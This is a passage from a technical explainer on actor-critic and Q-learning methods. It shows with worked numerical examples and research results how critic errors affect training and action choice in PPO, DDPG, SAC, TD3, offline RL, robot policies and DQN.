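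The critic had not learned to value the coin either. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, its estimates were much higher near the end, and a coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent was through it. An agent that tried to stay where the estimate was highest would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

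Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, even though the two shared a convolutional network. In training, the level ends at the wall, so moving right and heading for the wall require the same actions. The agent never went past the wall, so the critic's low estimates for positions beyond it were never used to update the actor. This is one game and one training method, but it shows that a PPO critic can be a poor guide to what its actor will pursue.

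### Critics in language-model training

In language-model training, a PPO critic typically estimates, at each token, how likely the finished answer is to be correct. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurate these estimates are on mathematics problems. The researchers closely approximated the true values by having the model complete each partial solution 256 times and counting the successes. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, the share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of these values started low and rose to 65%. Errors were larger later in a solution.

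The critic did worse at comparing alternatives. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. The critics still explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, a standard measure of how well a critic is trained. A critic can probably score well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, but when λ is below 1, the direction of the update depends on differences between the next steps, which this critic could hardly detect.

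These runs used λ = 1, which worked best in the team's search, so the critic was only a baseline. Its errors show how a lower λ would have biased the gradient.

VinePPO replaces the critic with fresh samples. At each reasoning step, the model writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. A later state's value still stands in for later reward, but this introduces no bias because the averages come from actual outcomes under the current policy. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed about two-thirds of the time, and each update took up to twice as long.

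Others have repaired the critic instead. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a school competition. Ordinary PPO scored 5 out of 100 because the model stopped reasoning and just gave answers. The repaired system scored 60, while DAPO, a method without a critic, scored 50.

One cause of the failure was initialising the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates therefore rose as an answer got longer, so tokens received credit even when they had not improved it. The other cause was setting λ to 0.95, which gives a reward 100 tokens away a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. The critic's estimates therefore almost entirely determined the training signal for both the actor and the critic.

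VAPO made three changes to address this:

- It trained the critic on full returns from a fixed policy before the actor began to learn. Without this step, the score fell from 60 to 11.
- It set λ to 1 for the critic's training targets and kept a lower λ for the actor. Using the same λ for both reduced the score to 33.
- It raised the actor's λ with the length l of the answer, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l). Without this adjustment, the score was 45.

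Removing any one of the four other changes, which did not concern the critic, lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. Even with the length rule, VAPO relied on its critic for most of a long answer, which helps to explain why pretraining mattered so much. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the rule gives λ = 0.998, which spreads the influence of the final reward over roughly the last 500 tokens instead of the last 20. The weight of that reward at the first token is only about two billionths.

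Later fixes change both the critic itself and how it is trained. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which a PPO critic predicts a fall in value where sampling shows a rise, or the reverse. TPPO's critic instead builds each estimate by adding up changes along the answer, rather than predicting every value independently. *Start Classifying* (2026) trains the critic by classification instead of regression, and the critic in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. *S3AC* (2026) combines better initialisation with continued value learning, and extends critic-based training to a 397-billion-parameter model.

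A critic's value depends partly on how much data goes into each update. Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise but not bias, so a method without a critic should catch up as batches grow. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in over 1,200 training runs, comparing PPO with the critic-free GRPO. Its version of PPO used VAPO's length rule with other constants in place of 0.05, and the critics saw information hidden from the actor.

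PPO generally led when batches were small. On mathematics problems, a constant of 0.1 gave the observed reward almost no weight at the start of an answer, and GRPO overtook this version of PPO from batches of about 1,000 answers. A constant of 1.5 raised that weight to about half, and GRPO matched PPO but did not overtake it. On harder tasks, PPO kept its lead up to larger batch sizes. In 200-step episodes with a simulated running robot, PPO with the two larger constants was still ahead at 65,536 episodes per update. With language-model agents working in a terminal, GRPO caught up only at the largest batch tested, 2,048 attempts, though Wei and colleagues did just one training run per setting on this task.

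## The critic as the actor's training objective in DDPG and SAC

In A2C and PPO, an action's credit usually includes some reward that the agent observed after taking it. DDPG and SAC use observed rewards only to train the critic, then adjust the actor's parameters to raise the critic's estimates for the actor's actions. If those estimates are wrong, the actor can correct the resulting errors only after further training improves the critic.

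Engineers use this arrangement mainly for continuous actions. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, which has 3^7 = 2,187 possible actions even with only three settings per joint. Finer control needs far more. Searching at every step for the action with the critic's highest estimate would be too slow. An actor trained to output high-scoring actions replaces the search with one pass through a network.

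### The deterministic policy gradient

Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, consider an actor μ that outputs a single action for each state instead of probabilities. If Q varies smoothly with the action, the algorithm can work out which small change to the action would raise Q, and then which changes to the actor's parameters θ would produce it. The chain rule combines the two:

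∇_θ Q(s, μ(s)) = ∇_θ μ(s) ∇_a Q(s,a), at a = μ(s)

The factor ∇_a Q is the slope of Q with respect to the action, and ∇_θ μ is how much the action changes with each parameter. If the slope is +2 and raising one parameter by 0.01 raises the action by 0.03, that change increases Q by about 0.06.

It is not obvious that following this gradient improves the policy, because a changed actor also visits different states. Silver and colleagues proved that it does, by much the same expansion as for the ordinary policy gradient. A deterministic policy has V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)), so

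∇V(s) = ∇_θ μ(s) ∇_a Q(s,a) + γE[∇V(s′)]

Expanding the second term state by state, as before, gives

∇J = E[ Σ_t γ^t ∇_θ μ(s_t) ∇_a Q(s_t,a) ]

Again, the gradient contains no derivative of the state probabilities. Researchers had believed that this gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

The deterministic policy gradient is the limit of the stochastic policy gradient as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. It is much easier to estimate because it averages over states but not over actions. In a one-state problem with 50-dimensional actions, the deterministic method outperformed its stochastic counterpart by several orders of magnitude.

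The theorem assumes the true Q. Silver and colleagues warn that with a learned critic, the update may not follow the true gradient, and may not even move the policy in a direction that increases expected return. They describe a "compatible" critic for which the update stays correct. It is a linear function of the action, with its slope fitted to that of the true Q by least squares, plus any function of the state. Such a critic is useful only near the actor's current action, because a linear function rises or falls without limit. The neural-network critics in deep agents do not meet these conditions.

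A function of the state, b(s), can still be added to any critic without changing the actor's updates, because Q(s,a) + b(s) has the same slope with respect to the action as Q(s,a). It drops out of every update, whereas a baseline in REINFORCE cancels only on average over many sampled actions. The counterpart of edit one, which adds 0.6 to the estimate for every action in a state, therefore does not change the actor's updates in that state or add noise to them. As in PPO, it can still do harm one step earlier, through bootstrapping.

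### DDPG step by step

Lillicrap and colleagues turned this theorem into a deep learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It keeps an actor, a critic and a slowly changing copy of each, called target networks. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The actor outputs an action for the current state. The agent adds random noise to it, because a deterministic actor does not explore by itself, and executes the result.
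2. The agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a large memory of past steps.
3. The algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each stored step, y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)), where Q′ and μ′ are the target networks.
4. It moves the critic's estimates Q(s,a) towards these targets.
5. It changes the actor's parameters in the direction ∇_θ μ(s) ∇_a Q(s,a), averaged over the states in the batch.
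6. It moves the target networks a small fraction of the way towards the current networks.

Step 1 does not use the critic. Step 5 uses the stored states but ignores the stored actions and rewards. It computes the critic's gradient with respect to the action, at the action the actor would choose now, which the agent may never have tried in that state. This is also why DDPG can learn from old data that earlier versions of the actor collected, although the update then only approximates the theorem's gradient.

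With one set of hyperparameters, DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, including legged locomotion and driving. In some cases it did better than a planner with full access to the simulator's dynamics.

### SAC and the exponential of Q

DDPG is also brittle. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) attribute this to the interplay between DDPG's deterministic actor and its critic. Their algorithm, SAC, uses a stochastic actor and rewards it for staying random. The agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by a temperature α. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probabilities across actions. The critic's estimates include future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards.

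Given a critic, the policy that best trades estimated value against entropy in a state is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. A practical actor, such as a network that outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, usually cannot represent this distribution exactly. Training therefore reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the actor and this target. That is equivalent to minimising

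E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a) ]

Z(s) is omitted because it does not depend on the actor's parameters. To compute the gradient, the algorithm feeds random noise into the actor, which turns it into an action, and then differentiates the critic with respect to that action. The gradient uses the same chain rule as DDPG, plus a term that encourages randomness.

In small problems with exact values, alternating between re-estimating Q and refitting the actor provably leads to the best policy the actor can represent, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

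Adding b(s) to Q multiplies both exp(Q/α) and Z(s) by exp(b(s)/α), so the target distribution stays the same. At the junction, with α = 0.2 and accurate estimates of 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right, the target probability of turning left is 88%, and edit one doesn't change it. Edit two raises the estimate for the right turn to 1.2, which lowers the probability of turning left to 27%. The odds of turning right grow by a factor of exp(0.6/0.2), about 20, and would grow more at a lower temperature. As in PPO, neither edit changes the agent's next turn.

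A follow-up by the same team, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), adjusts α automatically to keep the entropy near a chosen level. The team used it to teach Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in about two hours of real-world training. A computer on the robot ran the current policy and sent data to a workstation. The workstation trained the networks and sent back new policies, so the critic affected the robot's steps only through those policies.

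### A critic with the wrong slope

Suppose the action is a single number a, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and the true value in some state is

Q(a) = 1 − (a − 0.2)²

The best action is 0.2, with a value of 1. Now suppose the critic wrongly adds 0.8a, so that its estimate is

1 − (a − 0.2)² + 0.8a = 1.32 − (a − 0.6)²

The critic's slope is 1.2 − 2a, which is zero at a = 0.6. Starting from a = 0, with updates that each move the action by a quarter of the slope, training proceeds like this:

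| Updates | Action | Critic's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 1.32 | 0.84 |

After the first update, the estimate keeps rising while the true value falls. Anyone monitoring training by the critic's estimates would see steady improvement.

The critic's estimate is correct at the starting action, but its slope there is 1.2 instead of 0.4. At a = 0.4, the true slope is −0.4 and the critic's is +0.4, so the update moves the actor in the wrong direction. A critic that overestimated every action by 5 would still have the correct slope everywhere, so it would train the actor to output the best action, 0.2.

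SAC settles on the same action on average. Here exp(Q/α) is proportional to a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and variance α/2, which a Gaussian actor can match exactly. Sampling from it lowers the agent's average reward by another α/2, to 0.84 − α/2. The agent earns 0.84 if it uses the mean action instead, as Haarnoja's team did when evaluating SAC.

As with edit two under PPO, the mistaken preference is now in the actor's parameters, so the agent still chooses 0.6 if an engineer corrects or deletes the critic after training ends. (This does not settle whether the actor now counts as a desire, if the critic did.) If training resumed with the corrected critic, the actor would move back to 0.2.

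During ordinary training, the agent would try actions near 0.6 and receive about 0.84, which would lower the critic's estimate there. The speed of this correction depends on how the network generalises, since lowering the estimate at 0.6 may leave an overestimate at 0.7. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction.

### How training finds the critic's errors

The overestimate in the example is 0 at the starting action, 0.16 at the best action and 0.48 where the actor settles. It grows because training moves the actor towards actions with high estimates, and an estimate can be high either because the action is good or because the critic overestimates it.

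Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved a version of this for the deterministic policy gradient. Take one actor and make two alternative updates of equal, sufficiently small size. Actor A results from following the critic's gradient, and actor B from following the true gradient. If Q̂ is the critic's average estimate for an actor's actions and Q their average true value, then

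Q̂(A) ≥ Q̂(B) ≥ Q(B) ≥ Q(A)

The first inequality holds because A took the steepest path up the critic's estimates, and the last because B took the steepest path up the true values. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underestimate B on average. Together they imply that the critic either overestimates the value of the actor it has trained or, at best, estimates it correctly. In the steering example, the final actions follow the same order: 1.32 ≥ 1.16 ≥ 1 ≥ 0.84. Q-learning has a similar bias because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates, but DDPG has it without taking an explicit maximum.

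The bias from one update may be tiny, but it can grow because the critic's training targets use its own estimates for the actor's next actions. If the critic overestimates an action's value, training moves the actor toward that action, and the overestimate then enters the targets for earlier states.

To test whether DDPG's critic overestimates returns, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated walking tasks, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found clear overestimation on both tasks. Another test on Hopper suggests that the actor contributes to the problem. Without target networks, the critic's estimates were volatile but converged when the policy was fixed, whereas they diverged wildly when the policy kept learning from the critic.

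Their improved algorithm, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), makes three changes to DDPG:

- It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the training target. An overestimate then has to occur in both critics to get through. This can cause underestimates, but the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less.
- It updates the actor once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its errors before the actor responds to them.
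- It adds a little random noise to the next action in the target, so that a narrow peak in the critic's estimates gets averaged with its surroundings.

Underestimates can persist, as in PPO, but the results suggest that accepting them is usually worthwhile. On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, TD3's best average return was 4,372, compared with 889 for a version of DDPG with the same network design and tuning. On Hopper, the figures were 3,564 and 1,860.

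Taking the lower of two critic estimates mattered most in TD3. Without it, final return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793, so overestimation does not reduce performance equally on every task. Haarnoja et al. also adopted this method in SAC, which uses the lower estimate in both the actor's objective and the critic's targets.

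### Training critics for accurate slopes

These remedies target errors in the critic's values, but the actor learns from the critic's slope with respect to the action. Silver and colleagues argued that a critic close to the true Q will also have roughly the right slope, provided both are smooth. That need not hold for a neural network. If a critic's only error is a ripple of 0.01 sin(100a), its values are off by at most 0.01, but its slope can be off by as much as 1. In the steering example, that would be enough to reverse the update at a = 0.

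In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) proved that the error in the policy gradient is at most a constant times the average error in the critic's slope. The bound does not depend on errors in the critic's values. Their algorithm, MAGE, therefore trains the critic to make the derivative of the TD error with respect to the action small. This derivative is harder to compute than the TD error itself because a different action leads to a different next state. MAGE learns a differentiable model of the environment to trace that effect.

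Training the critic on slopes alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so D'Oro and Jaśkowski kept the TD error as a second term. On standard simulated control tasks, with five runs per task, MAGE learned at least as fast over the first 100,000 steps as an otherwise identical agent with conventional critic training, and as fast as two versions of TD3. These results support the idea that slopes are worth training directly, though the learned model introduces its own errors.

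### Getting a policy out of a fixed critic

Offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment, makes it possible to compare several uses of the same critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained critics first and then derived policies from them in three ways:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the actor to imitate the actions in the dataset, with exponentially more weight on those with higher estimated advantages.
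- DDPG+BC trains the actor to climb the critic's slope, as DDPG does, but with a second term that rewards imitating the dataset. BC stands for behavioural cloning, another name for imitation.
- SfBC trains an actor purely by imitation. At acting time it samples several actions from this actor and executes the one with the highest estimate.

Across 15,488 runs in eight environments, the choice among AWR, SfBC and DDPG+BC often affected performance more than how the critic was trained. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task with varied, mostly poor data, AWR scored 99 on average, SfBC 140 and DDPG+BC 191.

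Park and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how each method uses the critic. AWR never differentiates the critic and uses it only to weight the recorded actions that the actor copies, so the actor's output stays within the range of the data. DDPG+BC follows the critic's gradient, which can move the actor's output beyond that range. AWR also relies on a few heavily weighted examples and overfits to them when data is scarce.

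The imitation term makes this compatible with TD3's lesson that following a critic's gradient is dangerous. If the dataset's actions in the steering example are all at 0, and the actor is penalized by a² for departing from them, it settles at 0.3 instead of 0.6 and earns 0.99. However, the penalty's benefit depends on the data. If the recorded actions were at 1, the same kind of penalty would make the actor settle at 0.8 and earn 0.64, less than with no penalty.

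Park's team also found that the policies were often already about as good as they could get in states like those in the dataset. Most of the remaining loss came from unfamiliar states that the agent reached when it acted. They therefore tried using the frozen critic at acting time. Their method, on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), adjusts each action before the agent executes it:

a ← a + β∇_a Q(s,a)

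where β is a small step size. A second method, test-time training, instead keeps updating the actor's parameters during deployment. Both improved on the original policy and on SfBC in many of the eight tasks they tested. The critic evidently held some useful information about unfamiliar states that had not made its way into the actor.

OPEX is a one-line change to the code, but it lets a correction to the critic change the agent's next action without any training. If the actor has settled at 0.6 and an engineer then corrects the critic, a DDPG agent still executes 0.6. With OPEX and β = 0.25, the agent applies the true slope of −0.8 and executes 0.4, which raises the true value from 0.84 to 0.96.

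### Critics that stay on at deployment

Robotics researchers have applied this idea to vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually train these models to imitate demonstrations, which does not separate good actions from merely common ones. A critic used at deployment can make some of that distinction without any change to the model.

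The simplest way is to rank proposals, as SfBC does. *RoboMonkey* (2025) draws 16 candidate actions from a distribution fitted to a few samples from OpenVLA, an open VLA model, and a second trained model picks the one to execute. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) predicts the camera images that would follow each candidate sequence of actions, and an off-the-shelf model scores how much progress they show on the task. Such scores are looser than a critic's estimate of return, but they are used in the same way to choose actions. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), the scorer is a small probe that predicts success from the robot policy's internal activations. Ranking candidates in a simulator with this probe raised the success rate on a plate-pushing task from 26.7% to 44.3%.

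*HCPG-Flow* (2026) notes that choosing the highest-valued candidate inherits the critic's errors, especially for actions that were rare in the training data. The agent can choose only from the candidates, which limits the effect of these errors. With candidates at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, an agent using the faulty critic from the steering example chooses 0.4, which has a true value of 0.96. If 0.6 is added, the agent chooses it instead, and the true value falls to 0.84. Drawing more candidates therefore helps only as long as the critic ranks them correctly.

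Ranking also becomes expensive when actions have many dimensions, because good candidates are then rare. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, use the critic's slope instead. Their method, Q-guided flow (QGF), works with flow policies, which start from random noise and turn it into an action over a series of small steps. At each step, QGF adds a push in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Ideally, the result is a sample from

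π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)

where π₀ is the imitation policy. This is SAC's target distribution with the imitation policy as a starting point, and no actor ever trains on the critic.

The critic is trained only on finished actions, so its gradient at a half-finished, noisy action is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues show in a one-dimensional example that following this gradient leads to the wrong action, however strong the guidance. QGF instead estimates the finished action in one large step and takes the critic's gradient there. It outperformed earlier methods that use a critic only when choosing actions, and was competitive with the best methods that use the critic to train the actor.

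The temperature now sets how much the agent relies on the critic. If the critic's estimates are off by up to ε, they can change the relative odds of two actions by a factor of up to exp(2ε/α). With errors of up to 0.1, this factor is about 7 when α is 0.1 and about 22,000 when α is 0.02. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves a related exponential bound and concludes that no single fixed strength can both exploit a reliable critic and protect against an unreliable one. *GUARD* (2026), a system for robot hands, trains several critics and steers by a pessimistic estimate, their average minus a multiple of their disagreement, so it steers less strongly toward actions that only some critics rate highly.

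Running several critics at every step is slow. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict the correction to a half-finished action from how changing that action would affect the critic's estimate for the finished one. Each guided step runs 3.6 times faster than with QGF, and the robot doesn't need a critic when it acts. Fixing the critic after training would change the next action of a robot that uses QGF, but a robot with this small network would keep making the old corrections until someone retrained the network.

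## The critic as the rule of choice in Q-learning

A Q-learning agent has no actor. It chooses the available action with the highest estimate from the critic. An error in the critic can therefore change what the agent does next, whereas in A2C, PPO, DDPG and SAC it affects the agent's behaviour only through training.

### The update

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm makes the update

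Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The bracket is a TD error with the highest estimate at s′ in place of V(s′). The agent uses its critic to choose the action with the highest estimate, and during training it also uses the critic's highest estimate at s′ as a stand-in for later reward. DDPG's target has the same form, except that it uses the critic's estimate for the actor's action at s′ instead of the highest estimate.

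Even if the agent takes a random action at s′, the target assumes the action with the highest estimated value there. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of acting greedily from the next step on, however the agent behaves, so it can learn from old data or from another agent's experience.

Q-learning never stores a policy. The agent derives one from the critic's current estimates each time it acts, so without the critic it has no basis for choosing an action. In actor-critic methods, by contrast, only the policy finally determines decisions, as Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) point out in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*.

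### Edit two at acting time

At the junction, the accurate estimates are 1.0 for turning left and 0.6 for turning right, so the agent turns left. Edit two raises the entry for turning right to 1.2, so the agent turns right on its next trip, before any training.

The place on the right has its own entry, which is still 0.6, and the turn brings no reward, so the target for the turn is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for turning right falls to 1.2 + 0.5(0.6 − 1.2) = 0.9. The agent collects its reward of 0.6 and turns left on the next trip, because 0.9 is below the estimate of 1.0 for turning left. The wrong estimate decides the action, and the outcome of that action then corrects the estimate. The error reduces the agent's total reward by 0.4.

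Correction takes longer if the error also affects estimates for later steps. Suppose the edit had also raised the entry for the place on the right to 1.2. On the first trip, the target for the turn would be 1.2, the same as the inflated estimate, so only the entry for the place would fall, to 0.9. The agent would turn right twice more before the estimate for the turn dropped below 1.0. If learning had stopped before the edit, the agent would turn right on every trip.

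Edit one has no exact counterpart here, because the agent stores no separate value for the junction. The nearest equivalent adds 0.6 to the values of both turns. This raises them to 1.6 and 1.2, so the agent still turns left. As in the other methods, the inflated values can still do harm one step earlier.

### Exploration

As in PPO, underestimates are harder to correct. If the entry for turning left falls to 0.4 while the entry for turning right stays at 0.6, a purely greedy agent turns right on every trip. It receives the 0.6 it expected each time, so it has no error to learn from and never learns that turning left is worth 1.0.

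Most Q-learning agents therefore act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. With ε at 0.1, the agent would turn left on about one trip in 20. A single left turn would raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, enough to change the greedy choice.

Another rule, softmax, draws each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), the distribution that SAC trains its actor to match. Edit two shifts these probabilities in the same way it shifts SAC's target, but in a Q-learning agent the shift takes effect on the next turn.

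### Deep Q-networks

A video game whose states are images has too many states for a table with one entry per state and action. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015, replaces the table with a neural network. It takes in the last four frames of an Atari game and outputs an estimated value for each action, so the agent can find the greedy action in a single pass through the network. DQN also keeps a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that the algorithm updates every 10,000 steps. DDPG later borrowed the target network and DQN's replay buffer. During DQN's training, ε, the probability of choosing a random action, falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps.

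Correcting the entry for one turn in a table does not change the others. In a network, every estimate depends on shared parameters, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, sometimes enough to change the greedy action in those states.

### Why taking a maximum overestimates

Even if the critic's errors average to zero, the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 1.0, and each estimate is off by +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, independently of the other. The maximum is 0.7 if both estimates are low, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1.3 otherwise, so its average is 0.75 × 1.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 1.15.

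Bootstrapping compounds this overestimate. In an undiscounted chain of ten such choices, each step back adds another 0.15, so the estimate for the start would be 1.5 too high.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that errors in the value estimates can cause overestimation whatever their source. If a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m−1)) too high. If the errors are instead independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m−1)/(m+1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions in the full Atari set.

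The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better. With the junction's true values of 1.0 and 0.6 and the same errors of ±0.3, the average maximum is 1.05. The agent also goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, when the errors make the left estimate 0.7 and the right 0.9.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains each on different experiences. One set picks the best action in the next state and the other supplies its value. The second set is no more likely to overrate an action because the first does. With two equally good actions, the average target is exactly 1.0. At the junction it is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is below the value of the best turn but equal to what an agent choosing by the first set of estimates would earn on average.

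### What Double DQN showed

In a large network, these errors don't disappear on their own, even though a greedy agent tries the actions it overrates, as it did after edit two. After training lowers one inflated estimate, the maximum can select another, and the targets that should correct the estimates contain the same bias.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates during training with the discounted reward its best policies later collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its estimates grew enormously.

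Their remedy, Double DQN, changes only the target. The current network chooses the next action and the target network, which DQN already has, evaluates it:

y = r + γ Q′(s′, argmax_a Q(s′,a))

The team kept DQN's other settings, even though engineers had tuned them for DQN. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the mean from 241% to 330%. When games began from positions taken from human play, which an agent could not have memorised, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and to 116.7% with some tuning.

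Because the two agents differed only in the target, this is good evidence that overestimation had been harming DQN's choices. The harm varied greatly between games. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly inflated estimates, and changing the target lowered the score on some games, including Centipede, where it fell from 63% to 21%. Errors affect a greedy agent's choices only if they change the order of the actions, which a uniform overestimate does not do.

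The target network is an old copy of the current one, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimates for this reason. They trained two action-value functions with some shared layers on the original double Q-learning objective. The resulting agent overestimated less and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

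### How fast the greedy policy changes

A small update to the value estimates can change which action a greedy rule selects, whereas a small change in an actor's outputs usually shifts its action probabilities only slightly. If the two highest estimates are 1.00 and 0.99, lowering the first by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 changes the greedy action.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often a single update changes a network's greedy action. They compared the greedy actions before and after an update on states from the replay buffer. Across 15 Atari games, the action changed in about 9% of states for a Double DQN agent and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. At roughly 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in each state. When Schaul and colleagues asked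 more than 50 researchers, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

Much of this change does not improve play. In Pong, each update still flipped about 5% of the greedy actions long after the agent had stopped improving. Most flips were between actions with different effects. Churn stayed high with fixed training data, and with observed returns in place of bootstrapped targets. Freezing most of the network, which made the estimates a linear function of fixed features, reduced churn sharply. A training method that widens the gap between the best and second-best estimates also reduced it.

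Churn is a form of exploration. Double DQN agents with ε set to zero after the first 2% of training still did well in many games, because their constantly changing greedy policies tried enough different actions. The researchers then removed most of the churn from behaviour by having the agent act with its target network, which they updated only every 120,000 frames. With churn reduced and ε at zero, performance collapsed in most games.

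This complicates the editing test. At the junction, the values of the two turns differ by 0.4, so small disturbances don't change the agent's choice. But in a deep network where these gaps are small, training on entirely different states can change the next action, just as a deliberate edit can.

### Maximising over continuous actions

DQN can compare its 18 actions one by one. For continuous actions, DDPG trains an actor to output an action that approximately maximises the critic's value, but an agent can also search for a high-scoring action each time it acts.

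*QT-Opt* (2018), a version of Q-learning for camera-guided robotic grasping, uses the cross-entropy method to search for the action the critic scores highest. The agent draws a batch of random candidate actions, scores them with the critic, fits a new distribution to the best few and draws again from that. After some rounds the candidates cluster around actions with high estimates, and the robot executes the best one. The method doesn't need the critic's gradient, so actions can mix continuous and discrete parts. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning of Targeted Grasping with Active Vision for Mobile Manipulators* (2020) uses it to choose how to move the gripper and whether to open or close it. QT-Opt succeeded in 96% of grasps on unseen objects, according to *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019), which builds on it.

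Suppose a QT-Opt agent uses the faulty critic from the steering example, which peaks at 0.6 instead of 0.2, and starts its search with candidates at −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The critic scores 0.5 and 1 highest, so the next batch centres on 0.75, and within a few rounds the search converges on 0.6. If someone then repairs the critic, the QT-Opt agent moves to 0.2 on its next action, whereas a DDPG actor stays at 0.6 until training resumes.

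Searching also removes the safeguard that RoboMonkey and similar systems get from choosing among an imitation model's proposals. QT-Opt samples each new batch of actions near those the critic scored highly, so an isolated overestimate can lead the search towards a bad action. QT-Opt partly addresses this by using the lower of two value estimates in its training targets, as TD3 does.

### Choosing chess moves by value or by imitation

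Chess makes it possible to compare a critic that chooses with a policy that chooses, while keeping the network and the source of the training data the same. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess engine Stockfish 16 annotate positions from online games, and trained three kinds of network on its verdicts:

- An action-value network predicts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction.
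- A state-value network predicts the chance of winning from a position. The program uses the rules of chess to generate the position after each move, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- An imitation network predicts which move Stockfish rated best, and the program plays the most probable one.

None of the programs looks further ahead than a single move. The researchers first trained networks with nine million parameters on the same million games. The action-value program solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, the state-value program 77.5% and the imitation program 65.7%. In a tournament between them, the state-value program finished 257 Elo points above the imitation program, and the action-value program 492 points above it. (A lead of 250 points means taking about 81% of the points in a match.)

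The action-value network had an advantage because a position with 30 legal moves gives it 30 training examples but gives each of the other networks only one. When all three trained on 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value programs performed about equally well, scoring 252 and 264 points above the imitation program, with margins of error of about 22 points.

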